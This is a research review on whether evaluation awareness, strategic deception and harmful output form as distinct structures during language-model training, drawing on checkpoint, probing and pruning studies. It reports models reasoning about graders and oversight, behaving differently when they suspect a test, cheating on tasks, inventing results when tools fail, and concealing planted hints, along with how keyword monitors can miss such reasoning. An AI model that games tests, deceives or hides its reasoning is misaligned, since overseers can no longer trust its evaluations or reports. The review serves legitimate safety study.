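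Nayan and colleagues found a shallower slope when models classified transcripts themselves, with AUROC rising about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in model size. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. This fits the importance of SFT in OLMo 3. But instruction tuning also makes a model better at answering questions in general, so the gain might be just as large if the models sorted transcripts by topic. Scores also depend on how the question is worded. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, reports that a fixed set of prompts can underestimate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, more than the smallest of these gains.

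Both studies compare finished models, so a smooth trend across sizes does not rule out a jump inside each training run. Even if every model acquired the ability suddenly during training, final performance could still vary smoothly with model size.

### Reinforcement learning for capability

Reinforcement learning can increase evaluation awareness even without examples of it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its capability training, before any safety training. Although this training included no alignment scenarios, the share of responses that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests. It stayed at zero on capability tests.

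They also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is rewarded, graded or overseen. It increased on both kinds of test. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase there probably didn't come just from the model reasoning longer and so touching on more subjects.

In one scenario, the model finds out that scoring above a threshold on a quiz will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to underperform. In a second version, scoring below the threshold blocks deployment. Signs of evaluation awareness increased significantly over training only in the first version. The increase therefore appeared where knowing about the test could affect the best course of action, rather than as a uniform tendency to mention tests.

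This kind of reasoning is close to ordinary competence. When o3 faced an impossible programming task, it reasoned about whether hidden tests would check its changes. Programmers do the same for good reasons, and rewarding a model for passing hidden tests encourages this reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya expect metagaming to be broadly useful for earning reward. Although metagaming increased, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated over the same training without a significant net change.

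The stages between the end of this capability training and release reduced metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses in the log scenario, barely changed it in the programming task, and raised it from 23.5% to 54.5% in the quiz. The researchers could not yet tell whether a fall meant that the model had better reasons for behaving well or that it had stopped writing down the bad ones. During training, the model also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight outside the scenario, so a monitor built on keywords from an early checkpoint would have missed many later cases.

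Another developer, Anthropic, reported the same kind of growth. Its figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, cited in *EvalDetectBench*, show mentions of testing rising from 20% to 80% over the model's training.

### The newest models

Recent models show more evaluation awareness, but the measures differ too much to plot on one curve. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more than earlier models, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have been modest. Anthropic also found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words.

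Investigators used interpretability tools to look for internal signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found strong enough signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

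One abrupt difference appears between released versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Telling the models that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment. They also compare two finished products, so the change could have developed gradually during training.

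Telling a model that it is being tested does not always have such an effect. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse on safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was meant to measure substantially raised its results if the description was correct and lowered them if it was wrong. If this holds more widely, the dangerous part of evaluation awareness is the inference about what the testers want, which a probe for the presence of a test would not capture.

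### Looking for a jump

No study here shows evaluation awareness appearing suddenly during a training run. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities and propensities as models scale among the limitations of its risk assessment.

The best candidate for such a transition is the step from the OLMo 3 base model to SFT, where mentions of testing became common and the probe's direction changed. Bharadwaj and Kirk took no measurements between the two stages, so they cannot say how quickly the mentions increased. Even a fast increase would not be surprising, because a model soon picks up phrases that are common in the answers it trains on.

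RLVR offers a better chance of finding a transition, because the model learns from its own responses. But the ten RLVR checkpoints were on average 250 steps apart, too far to tell a jump from a steady climb. The rate for each benchmark also comes from an effective sample of only about 200, so if the true rate were 10%, a rise of less than about 6 points between neighbouring checkpoints would be hard to distinguish from chance.

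Mentions of testing rose and fell at roughly the same checkpoints on all five benchmarks, which independent sampling errors would not produce. Bharadwaj and Kirk infer a shared propensity that each benchmark triggers to a different degree. Changes in the length of the reasoning could also explain the pattern, since longer texts have more room for a remark about testing. The check that Schoen and Nitishinskaya made for o3 would help settle this for OLMo 3.

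So far, evaluation awareness seems to spread the way other habits do. SFT copies it from examples, and reinforcement learning strengthens it where it is useful. But none of the training studies tracked a closely matched harmless habit through the same checkpoints, so we can't tell whether the timing is unusual. OLMo 3's improving use of the reasoning format is a poor match because formatting requires no inference about the situation.

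A model's suspicion that a question is someone's homework would be a good comparison for its suspicion that it is being tested. Homework and benchmark questions look alike, and both suspicions require a guess about who is asking and why. Researchers could count remarks about homework with the same kind of judge, build a probe from similar pairs of prompts, and measure how far the probe's direction turns at each stage. They would also need to check how often each kind of remark occurs in the training answers, since a habit with more examples will spread faster. If both suspicions grew at the same steps, the model would be getting better at reading context in general. If suspicions of testing jumped alone, despite equal exposure in the data, that would be the first evidence that evaluation awareness has a transition of its own.

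## Does the ability to deceive form as a separate structure?

Evaluation awareness is most dangerous when a model uses it to mislead the people running the test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. To do this, a model has to represent what is true and what the other party believes, plan what to say or do, and choose to mislead.

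Most of the abilities on that list are also useful for honest work. A tutor who corrects a student's mistake needs to know the right answer, guess what the student believes instead, and plan an explanation. So a developer who sees one of these abilities form is seeing an ordinary capability gain. Only the choice to mislead, or the way a model combines the abilities, could be specific to deception.

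### How a truth direction forms

In many language models, a boundary in activation space separates true statements from false ones, and the direction across it is called a truth direction. This direction forms during training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes perfectly separated true from false statements in Llama-3.1-8B, but performed near chance (AUROC 0.50 to 0.58) when the model's weights were random.

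Training only requires a language model to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why the model would form such a direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the direction forms because false statements tend to occur together. A model that detects one false statement can then better predict the statement that follows.

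They tested this idea in a toy world where each text has four tokens, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Each of 512 subjects has one correct attribute. In 99% of the texts both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. Suppose a network has memorised the facts and can tell from the first pair which kind of text it is reading. With many possible attributes, this lowers its loss on the last token by

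$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the share of true texts. The gain is about 0.69 when half the texts are true, but only 0.056 when 99% are.

A network with a single attention layer learned this task in two phases. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and then gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 even in false texts. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or about a million examples. At roughly the same time, the network began to lower the probability of the correct attribute in false texts.

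Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a simplified version of the network. The attention layer adds a pattern for the attribute expected of the subject and subtracts the pattern for the attribute actually in the text. The two cancel if the statement is true, but if it is false, both remain and make the activation vector longer. The network then rescales every vector to the same length, which shrinks the other components more in longer vectors. Suppose one of those components has size 1, and the squared length of the whole vector is 2 for true statements and 4 for false ones. After rescaling to length 1, that component is 0.71 for true statements and 0.5 for false ones, so a threshold of 0.6 separates them.

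A higher share of true texts delayed the truth direction, as the small gain would suggest. The direction still formed when 99.9% of the texts were true, but not when all were. Small transformers with two to nine layers went through the same two phases when Ravfogel and colleagues trained them on short factual sentences.

An alarm for sudden change would go off at around batch 7,500. By then the network can detect that a statement is false and give less weight to an answer it has memorised as correct, an ability that lying requires. But it does this because the text is unreliable, and the same mechanism makes it more confident when the text is reliable. Preventing this transition would make the network a worse predictor.

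### Truth directions in large models

The abruptness may be particular to the toy world. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, using a probe to tell whether the preceding statements were true. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.47 at step 1,000 to 0.65 at step 5,000, 0.75 at step 20,000 and 0.83 at the end. They suggest that the two phases overlap because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. They also found no evidence that rescaling creates the separation in Pythia-6.9B, so the mechanism there may be different.

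Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found a similarly gradual trend in OLMo 3. Their probes were tested on pairs of statements that differed only in the answer, such as whether a man served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. In the 7B model, probe error (1 minus AUROC) fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.111 in the released base model. SFT lowered it to about 0.096, and the later stages hardly changed it. Part of this improvement probably comes from the model learning more facts, since no probe can pick the true statement if the model never learned which branch the man served in.

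Post-training seems to leave the truth direction largely intact. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that truth probes transferred between base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with little loss of accuracy.

Some measures of truth-tracking rise and fall during pretraining. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of true claims that sounded true and false claims that sounded false, then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Over pretraining, the models switched back and forth between following what is true and following what sounds true. A developer could therefore see several sudden changes in truth-tracking without any of them being related to deception.

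### Modelling beliefs and planning

Psychologists test whether children understand other people's beliefs by telling them a story in which someone moves an object, sometimes while its owner is away, and asking where the owner will look for it. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave 192 such passages to checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2. The Pythia models performed at chance at every size. The 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models improved, but only late in the first stage of pretraining. The 13B model could generally report the basic facts of a scene before it could correctly answer questions about false beliefs.

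Even then the ability was fragile. When the owner had missed the move, the 13B model did better than chance if the passage ended with what the owner "thinks", but worse than chance if it ended with where the owner looks for the object. The word "thinks" also pushed the model towards the old location when the owner had watched the move. Late in pretraining, its accuracy suddenly rose on some of the false-belief passages and suddenly fell on the "thinks" passages in which the owner had watched the move. At least part of the change was a new response to the word "thinks", but someone who tracked only the false-belief score might have recorded it as the sudden arrival of an ability to model minds.

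Fully trained models can represent what a character believes separately from the facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which probes decoded both from the activations of two 7B models. A model needs this separation to deceive someone, but also to explain a misunderstanding.

Planning also looks like a general ability. Smith and colleagues note that current models struggle to carry out complicated deceptive plans without writing out their reasoning. But doing without written reasoning limits their other abilities too, so this dependence is not specific to deception.

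### Could the combination leave its own trace?

A model might still need special connections to turn these ordinary parts into deception. The best evidence for this comes from Merrill and Srivastava's *The Point of No Return* (2026). They put four reasoning models in five situations where misleading someone gives an advantage, such as selling a car with hidden defects, but never told them to deceive. They then cut each reasoning text at various points, generated 50 continuations from each point, and counted how many ended in deception.

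The probability of deception often stayed flat for many sentences and then jumped. Depending on the model, between 16% and 58% of the deceptive texts contained a sentence that raised this probability by more than 30 percentage points. Changes in attention from one sentence to the next helped predict these jumps even in a situation left out of the training data, whereas word-based cues transferred poorly. The researchers could also suppress the jumps using small sets of attention heads, under 10% of the total. Sets chosen in one situation also worked in the others.

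These heads may help a model settle on any course of action, because the models also committed abruptly to honesty, with an equally large drop in 21% to 71% of the honest texts. The heads would be a causal signature of deception if they served only that purpose. A useful control would be to have the models write the wrong options for a multiple-choice exam. This requires knowing the right answer, guessing what students might believe and inventing a plausible falsehood, but it deceives nobody about the writer's purpose. The labels are also imperfect. In a maze task, every recommended move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model misread the maze.

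Deception may not have a common mechanism. One researcher who has reverse-engineered grokking says it is not obvious whether sophisticated behaviours like deception will be a single circuit or many. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by 0.032, while the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. That comparison is biased towards the specialised probes because the researchers chose them after seeing the results.

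Smith and colleagues compare deception to discovered attacks in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program that often plays discovered attacks may have no component for them, because each one comes out of its general search for good moves. Deception could likewise be a pattern in behaviour without a shared internal cause.

Timing would not show whether deception forms as a separate structure either. Another researcher guesses that deception develops more smoothly than simpler skills, because combinations of many parts tend to average out. But if deception needs several parts to work at once, its success rate could rise sharply without any new structure, just as a score for whole answers can jump while accuracy on each token improves steadily.

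### What deception probes detect

Researchers often train deception probes by telling a model to be honest or to lie and comparing its activations. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) found that truth probes trained in one condition often worked in the other up to about layer 23. After that, many gave reversed answers, with accuracy as low as 10%. In another fully trained model, *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found that signals of lying were weak in the early layers and became pronounced from about layer 15. Lying on instruction therefore seems to share much of its early processing with honest answering and diverge later.

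The later difference may reflect the instruction to lie more than the lie itself. *Representations in Motion* (2026) reports that when a model was told to lie but failed, its activations along the honest–lie direction still matched those of successful lies. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that probes trained on such instructions capture deceptive intent, but a probe that detects only the instruction could give similar results.

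Wording is another confounder. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge therefore detects the lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without looking inside the model.

Al Zami and colleagues built directions from the model's activations while it played deceptive and honest characters. These directions ranked the lies well, but mainly because they tracked the replies' wording. When the researchers kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", 78 of them lies and 112 honest, the directions at the middle layer did no better than random directions.

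A different direction worked better. It came from comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of four models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. It detects whether the model knows the answer, which an honest model also needs to represent, so it is evidence of a lie only when the model denies knowing.

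Probe results can also make it look as if training reversed a model's representation of truth and formed a deceptive mechanism. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study in which the average AUROC of probes outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after RLVR. If the model gives the prescribed answer in every example used to train a probe, and that answer is always true, the examples don't distinguish true answers from prescribed ones. In the paper's own experiments, probes trained this way scored near zero on deceptive examples, while probes trained on both honest and deceptive examples scored 1.000, so the information about truth was still in the model.

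### Signals before an agent deceives

Most of these experiments instruct or pressure a model to deceive. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, studied deception that arises without either. They gave an agent based on Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. The agent sometimes reported the problem and sometimes invented a result. For each run, they identified the first step that revealed the outcome and trained a detector only on activations from earlier steps.

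On 500 test runs, half honest and half deceptive, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.894. A version that ignored the last seven steps before the decisive one reached 0.904, although only longer runs have enough steps for this. When the researchers applied their detectors from the start of each run, the average AUROC rose from 0.51 after one step to 0.80 after ten. This rise occurred within individual tasks, while the model's parameters were fixed, so it does not show how the signal formed in training.

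Li and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the honest average in 264 runs that the detector had flagged. Of the 216 that would have ended in deception, 121 became honest, while 13 of the 48 that would have been honest became deceptive. The direction therefore affects behaviour, though not always as intended. A direction that detects deception well may control it poorly, since *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that how well a direction works for detection can differ from how well it works for control.

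Li and colleagues caution that their labels record what the agent did, which may not reveal what it intended. The detector may be picking up a tendency to improvise when something is missing. Runs where the user asked for placeholder data would test this, because the agent would still invent content but without misleading anyone.

### Error, reflex or role-play?

Researchers usually separate a lie from an error by checking that the model gives the right answer when it has no reason to lie. Smith and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because a model that can give the true answer may still give a false one for reasons other than strategic deception.

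An apparent ability to deceive may be only a reflex. Researchers can fine-tune a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, but that model has probably learned to respond to a name, without aiming to change what Alice believes. To test for strategy, researchers would have to change what the user knows or suspects and see whether the model adapts its behaviour accordingly.

The model may also be playing a part. One prompt from the honesty test MASK gives it the role of a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its rigid posture and racing adrenaline, as a novelist might. MASK would count this as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it very often named AI researchers and engineers.

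A prompt can change what a model treats as true. Gemini, after being told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, largely kept to that identity when questioned, but a simple request to stop role-playing almost always ended its MASK roles. If the prompt really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was mistaken but honest.

These ambiguities complicate the search for a signature because a probe trained on examples of reflexes and role-play may learn to recognise triggers and fiction instead of deception. Researchers lack a set of clear cases that would expose this mistake. They can use written reasoning to label deception while models still spell out their deceptive plans, but those labels miss any deception that a model does not write down.

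### Having a concept and using it

In 2024, Anthropic researchers found features related to lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet. They warned against inferring too much from this, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A model trained on novels and court reports would probably represent lying even if it never lied.

Models' behaviour also shows a gap between the ability to deceive and its use. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that newer models do better on deception tests whose prompts give them a goal that requires deceiving someone. Such results show greater ability, but not that the model has developed a deceptive goal. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that models that readily lie on instruction do not necessarily lie when they only have an incentive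 to. A signature of the ability to lie would therefore be a poor guide to which models will lie.

### Deception across checkpoints

No published study appears to have observed a deception-specific structure forming across training checkpoints. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of research on deception in language models, lists how deception changes during training as a priority for future work. Existing checkpoint studies track either the components of deception or outward behaviour.

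In a behavioural case study of OLMo 3, Dhoot planted a wrong answer in the metadata of 100 exam questions and tested a checkpoint from each of four training stages. Among the responses that followed this hint, Dhoot measured concealment as the share that did not mention it in their reasoning.

The base model had the highest concealment rate, but almost entirely because of its formatting. In 85% of cases it produced very long texts that didn't address the metadata and often repeated the question. After SFT, the model followed the hint nearly twice as often, but concealment fell to 43%. In about half of cases it worked out the right answer, pointed out the conflict and then followed the hint anyway. Concealment rose above 50% after DPO and changed little after RLVR.

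After DPO, the model often altered a constant or dropped a minus sign so that its working led to the planted answer. This looks deceptive, but a preference for confident, tidy solutions could also produce it, since the model stopped openly doubting itself at the same stage. A trend in concealment is also hard to interpret, because the same score reflected broken formatting at one checkpoint and doctored arithmetic at another.

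*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The researchers trained versions of each to believe either that the grader rewards honesty or that it rewards completing the task. The early checkpoint broke a promise in 24% of cases when it believed the grader rewards honesty, and in 40% when it believed the grader rewards completing the task. The gap was much larger for the late checkpoint, which broke the promise in only 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewards honesty. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive to its beliefs about the grader, which made it more honest under one belief and less honest under the other. The change inside the model between those checkpoints was therefore not simply a mechanism for deceiving.

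## Do models produce harmful output with separate parameters?

Harmful answers are easy to collect and label, unlike clear examples of deception. With enough of them, researchers can work out which of a model's parameters the answers depend on, and whether useful work depends on the same ones. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far that a dangerous behaviour is internally distinct. When the researchers set a tiny fraction of a model's weights to zero, the model lost much of its ability to give harmful answers but kept most of its other abilities.

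### Finding the weights

Orgad and colleagues collected answers to 412 harmful requests from a version of each model whose refusals they had disabled. For each weight $w$, they estimated how much the loss $L$ on these answers would change if the weight were zero:

$$L(0) - L(w) \approx -w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

If $w = 0.5$ and the gradient is $-0.2$, removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer about 10% less likely.

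Many of the highest-scoring weights probably matter for writing any answer. The researchers therefore computed similar scores on 412 ordinary instructions and kept the weights whose removal would affect those answers most, in either direction. They set the other high-scoring weights to zero. In three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, these were about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.001% is 80,000 weights.

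Tests of the pruned models used requests from a different collection and several known ways of bypassing safeguards. A classifier scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a harmless reply, to 1, for a full and specific harmful answer. Pruning usually lowered the scores sharply, but not always to near zero. In the hardest test, which combined disabled refusals with a second bypass, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and Qwen2.5-32B still scored 0.46 after pruning.

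Pruning reduced general ability much less. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5-14B. The largest losses were in following instructions, and the pruned models also refused more often than they should have.

Weights identified from malware examples alone also supported hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had removed every malware example that also belonged to the category they were testing. The weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other but almost not at all with those for answering trivia questions. Some of that difference may come from format, since harmful answers are often long instructions and trivia answers are a few words. Sparing the weights for ordinary instructions should reduce this problem, but long, harmless how-to guides would be a closer control than trivia.

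### Does the method separate any ability?

Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network had almost no effect on harmful answers or general ability. Removing the next-ranked weights reduced harmful answers less than removing the top-ranked ones. The result therefore depends on which weights the researchers remove, not just how many.

As a further control, Orgad and colleagues tested whether the method can isolate any ability it targets. They scored weights on 1,000 trivia questions and removed those that supported factual recall. In all three models, harmful answering fell roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy. The method did not separate factual knowledge from harmful answering, which fits the evidence that unlearning hazardous knowledge also damages harmless knowledge.

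This control shows that the method cannot isolate every ability, but factual recall is unusually hard to isolate because nearly every useful answer, including harmful answers, draws on facts. A narrow, harmless habit, such as answering in rhyme, would be a better test of whether separability is related to danger.

The study includes one comparison with a desirable narrow behaviour, refusal. Removing a small set of weights that support refusal made the models refuse far less but left trivia accuracy almost unchanged, at 67% in Llama-3.1-8B and 69% in Qwen2.5-14B. So a behaviour can have separable weights without being dangerous.

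### Producing harm and understanding it

The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Llama-3.1-8B identified essentially all the harmful requests, as before, and its explanations scored 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6. Qwen2.5-14B's explanations fell further, from 5.0 to 3.9. Llama also labelled 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. The pruned models often refused even to discuss a harmful request, so the researchers had to bypass these refusals to take the measurements.

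Much of the knowledge behind the harmful answers also survived pruning. After fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples, the pruned models largely regained the ability to produce harmful answers, although some of these answers had the right structure but no usable content. The removed weights therefore contribute more to producing harmful answers than to knowledge of their subject. Monitoring only these weights could miss an increase in a model's knowledge of toxins.

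The weights behind harmful answers are few, but they are also spread widely through the network. For refusal, removing the relevant weights from five to seven consecutive layers had as much effect as removing them everywhere. For harmful answers, the smallest range that achieved this in Llama-3.1-8B covered half the layers, and in the two Qwen models even half was not enough.

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, trace harmful generation mainly to late layers. They gave models a harmful request, replaced some activations with those from a nearly identical harmless request, and measured how far the next-token prediction moved towards the harmless case. The first token of a reply often settles whether the model refuses, so they may have located the decision to comply. Orgad and colleagues instead measured the content of whole answers.

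### Separation grows with safety training

Orgad and colleagues repeated the pruning at six checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. At each one, they looked for the pruning that most reduced harmful answers while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. They also tested the three assistant checkpoints with refusals disabled, to see whether pruning did more than make the model refuse.

| Checkpoint after | Harm score before pruning | Reduction from pruning | Reduction with refusals disabled |
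|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 0.70 | 37.1% | not tested |
| Mid-training on selected data | 0.65 | 46.4% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 0.67 | 70.4% | not tested |
| SFT | 0.59 | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 0.28 | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After main pretraining, pruning reduced harm by 37% but lowered trivia accuracy by 5 points, a large loss for a model that answered only 38% of the questions correctly. Separation had improved by the end of training on long texts, when pruning first made the model somewhat more cautious. Separation looked strong after SFT, but pruning worked mainly by raising the refusal rate from 46% to 96%. With refusals disabled, pruning did not seriously impair harmful answering until the DPO stage. When the allowed loss in trivia accuracy was 10 points, it then reduced harmful answering by 94% after DPO and 96%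 after reinforcement learning.

Other model families mostly fit this pattern. In the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, pruning reduced harmful answers by 47.5% within the 5-point limit, compared with 92.2% in the aligned version. Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained to follow instructions but not explicitly for safety, and pruning reduced its harmful answers by only 12.2% when refusals were disabled. The pretrained Qwen models are an exception, with reductions above 93%. They already refused or gave warnings in 40% to 48% of cases, and Orgad and colleagues suspect that their pretraining data included safety-related examples.

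The separation also becomes stronger in larger models. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, the researchers could not separate harmful answering from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters. They could at 7 billion, but with a significant loss of general ability. The separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion.

The evidence that safety training causes the separation is good but incomplete. DPO came after SFT in OLMo 3, so some of the separation might have come from the extra training, whatever its content. Pretrained models also do not reliably follow instructions, so Orgad and colleagues had to start those models' harmful answers with text from the assistant versions. The researchers acknowledge that a controlled training experiment is needed. A useful one would run DPO from the same SFT checkpoint with and without the safety examples, keeping the amount of training equal.

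Among these checkpoints, the one after main pretraining had the highest harm score and the weakest separation, while the DPO checkpoint had the lowest harm score and much stronger separation. Separation therefore seems to reflect how far safety training has progressed more than how dangerous the model is. It would be a poor early alarm because it would be weak during pretraining, when the model is acquiring much of the knowledge that harmful answers use.

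*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) starts from a different hypothesis, that models retain unsafe behaviour from pretraining in sparse subnetworks. The OLMo 3 results do not rule this out, because such a subnetwork could exist early on and share most of its weights with useful abilities. In that case, a monitor could not use those weights to tell dangerous structure from harmless structure.

### From removable to distinct

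If removing certain weights largely eliminates a behaviour, the behaviour depended on them. Those weights may still not work on their own, or may also support a useful ability that nobody tested. Orgad and colleagues note that the weights they identified are necessary but not sufficient, since a model that keeps only these weights stops working altogether. The full mechanism for harmful answers must include general language processing.

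A follow-up study shows how a shared mechanism can look separate. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) applied the same method to sycophancy, defined here as a model adopting a user's false belief. Removing 1,000 weights from each of two models reduced sycophancy, even with new questions and new wording. Scores on reading, factual knowledge and programming hardly changed. On those tests alone, sycophancy would seem to have its own mechanism.

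But the pruned models also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, including when these sources were right. Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only examples in which a model followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 selected weights were the same as before. Chance would produce almost no overlap, because the method selects only about one in ten million of the available weights. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share many weights but also rely on different ones. The shared weights support a model's ability to change its answer when it gets new information, which is useful when the information is reliable.

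Pruning a model to stop harmful answers may also impair closely related abilities that standard benchmarks don't measure. Orgad and colleagues found one example by asking harmless questions about personal finance, which resemble requests that models learn to refuse, such as how to trade on inside information. Pruning cut the share of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered at length from 86% to 12% and raised the share it refused from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models usually still answered, but often apologised first. Other related tasks worth testing include writing crime fiction, auditing security and answering emergency doctors' questions about drug overdoses.

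The method also needs harmful examples to locate the weights. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* goes further and collects unsafe answers from the particular model it will prune, because a request labelled unsafe may not produce an unsafe answer. Examples of one kind of harm can help locate the weights for another, as malware examples do for hate speech, so the need for examples is less restrictive. But all the harms tested were answers to requests that models learn to refuse, so the shared weights may reflect that common training rather than a general property of danger.

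Emergent misalignment is the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, proposed that it occurs because harmful capabilities are compactly organised. In the revised version, removing the weights for harmful answers before fine-tuning only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, so those weights do not fully account for it.

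A different set of weights worked much better. Orgad and colleagues found it by fine-tuning models on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports and using the resulting answers to score the weights. They then removed the selected weights from the original model and fine-tuned it again. The pruned model learned the narrow behaviour just as well, but gave fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Removing weights found with one subject usually also helped when the model was fine-tuned on another. But no single set of weights covered both kinds of harmful behaviour, and finding each set required its own examples.

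Some evidence also conflicts with a clean division between safe and unsafe structure. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) identified the main directions in which safety training moves a model's weights. Later changes along those directions were especially effective at teaching the model both mathematics and harmful behaviour. Removing these directions from an update trained on a mixture of the two weakened both kinds of learning.

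Both results can be true. The main directions of a weight change combine very many weights, so they could easily fail to show a special role for one weight in 100,000. Model size may also matter, since Ponkshe and colleagues studied models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and the Qwen models that Orgad and colleagues tested in that range separated only weakly or with drawbacks. But size is at most part of the explanation, because OLMo 3 7B separated clearly after DPO.

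### One direction or several?

Studies of activations also disagree about how unified harm and safety are. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues identified a single direction that controls refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes this result as the starting point for a more complicated picture. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees.

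Even so, pushing activations along any of these directions increased refusals in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for more information. Different directions can therefore act as one control, though not a completely unified one, because removing the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for several kinds of request unrelated to safety.

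Recognising harm is also distinct from refusing a request. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), models judged whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing activations along a harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction also varied more between kinds of risk than the refusal direction.

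Much of this ability to recognise harm comes from pretraining. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that probes separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944 in models without safety training, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 in their aligned versions. A classifier based only on which words a request contained reached about 0.84, so vocabulary accounts for a good part of the signal. The probes detect harmful subject matter in requests, which doesn't show how the model will respond.

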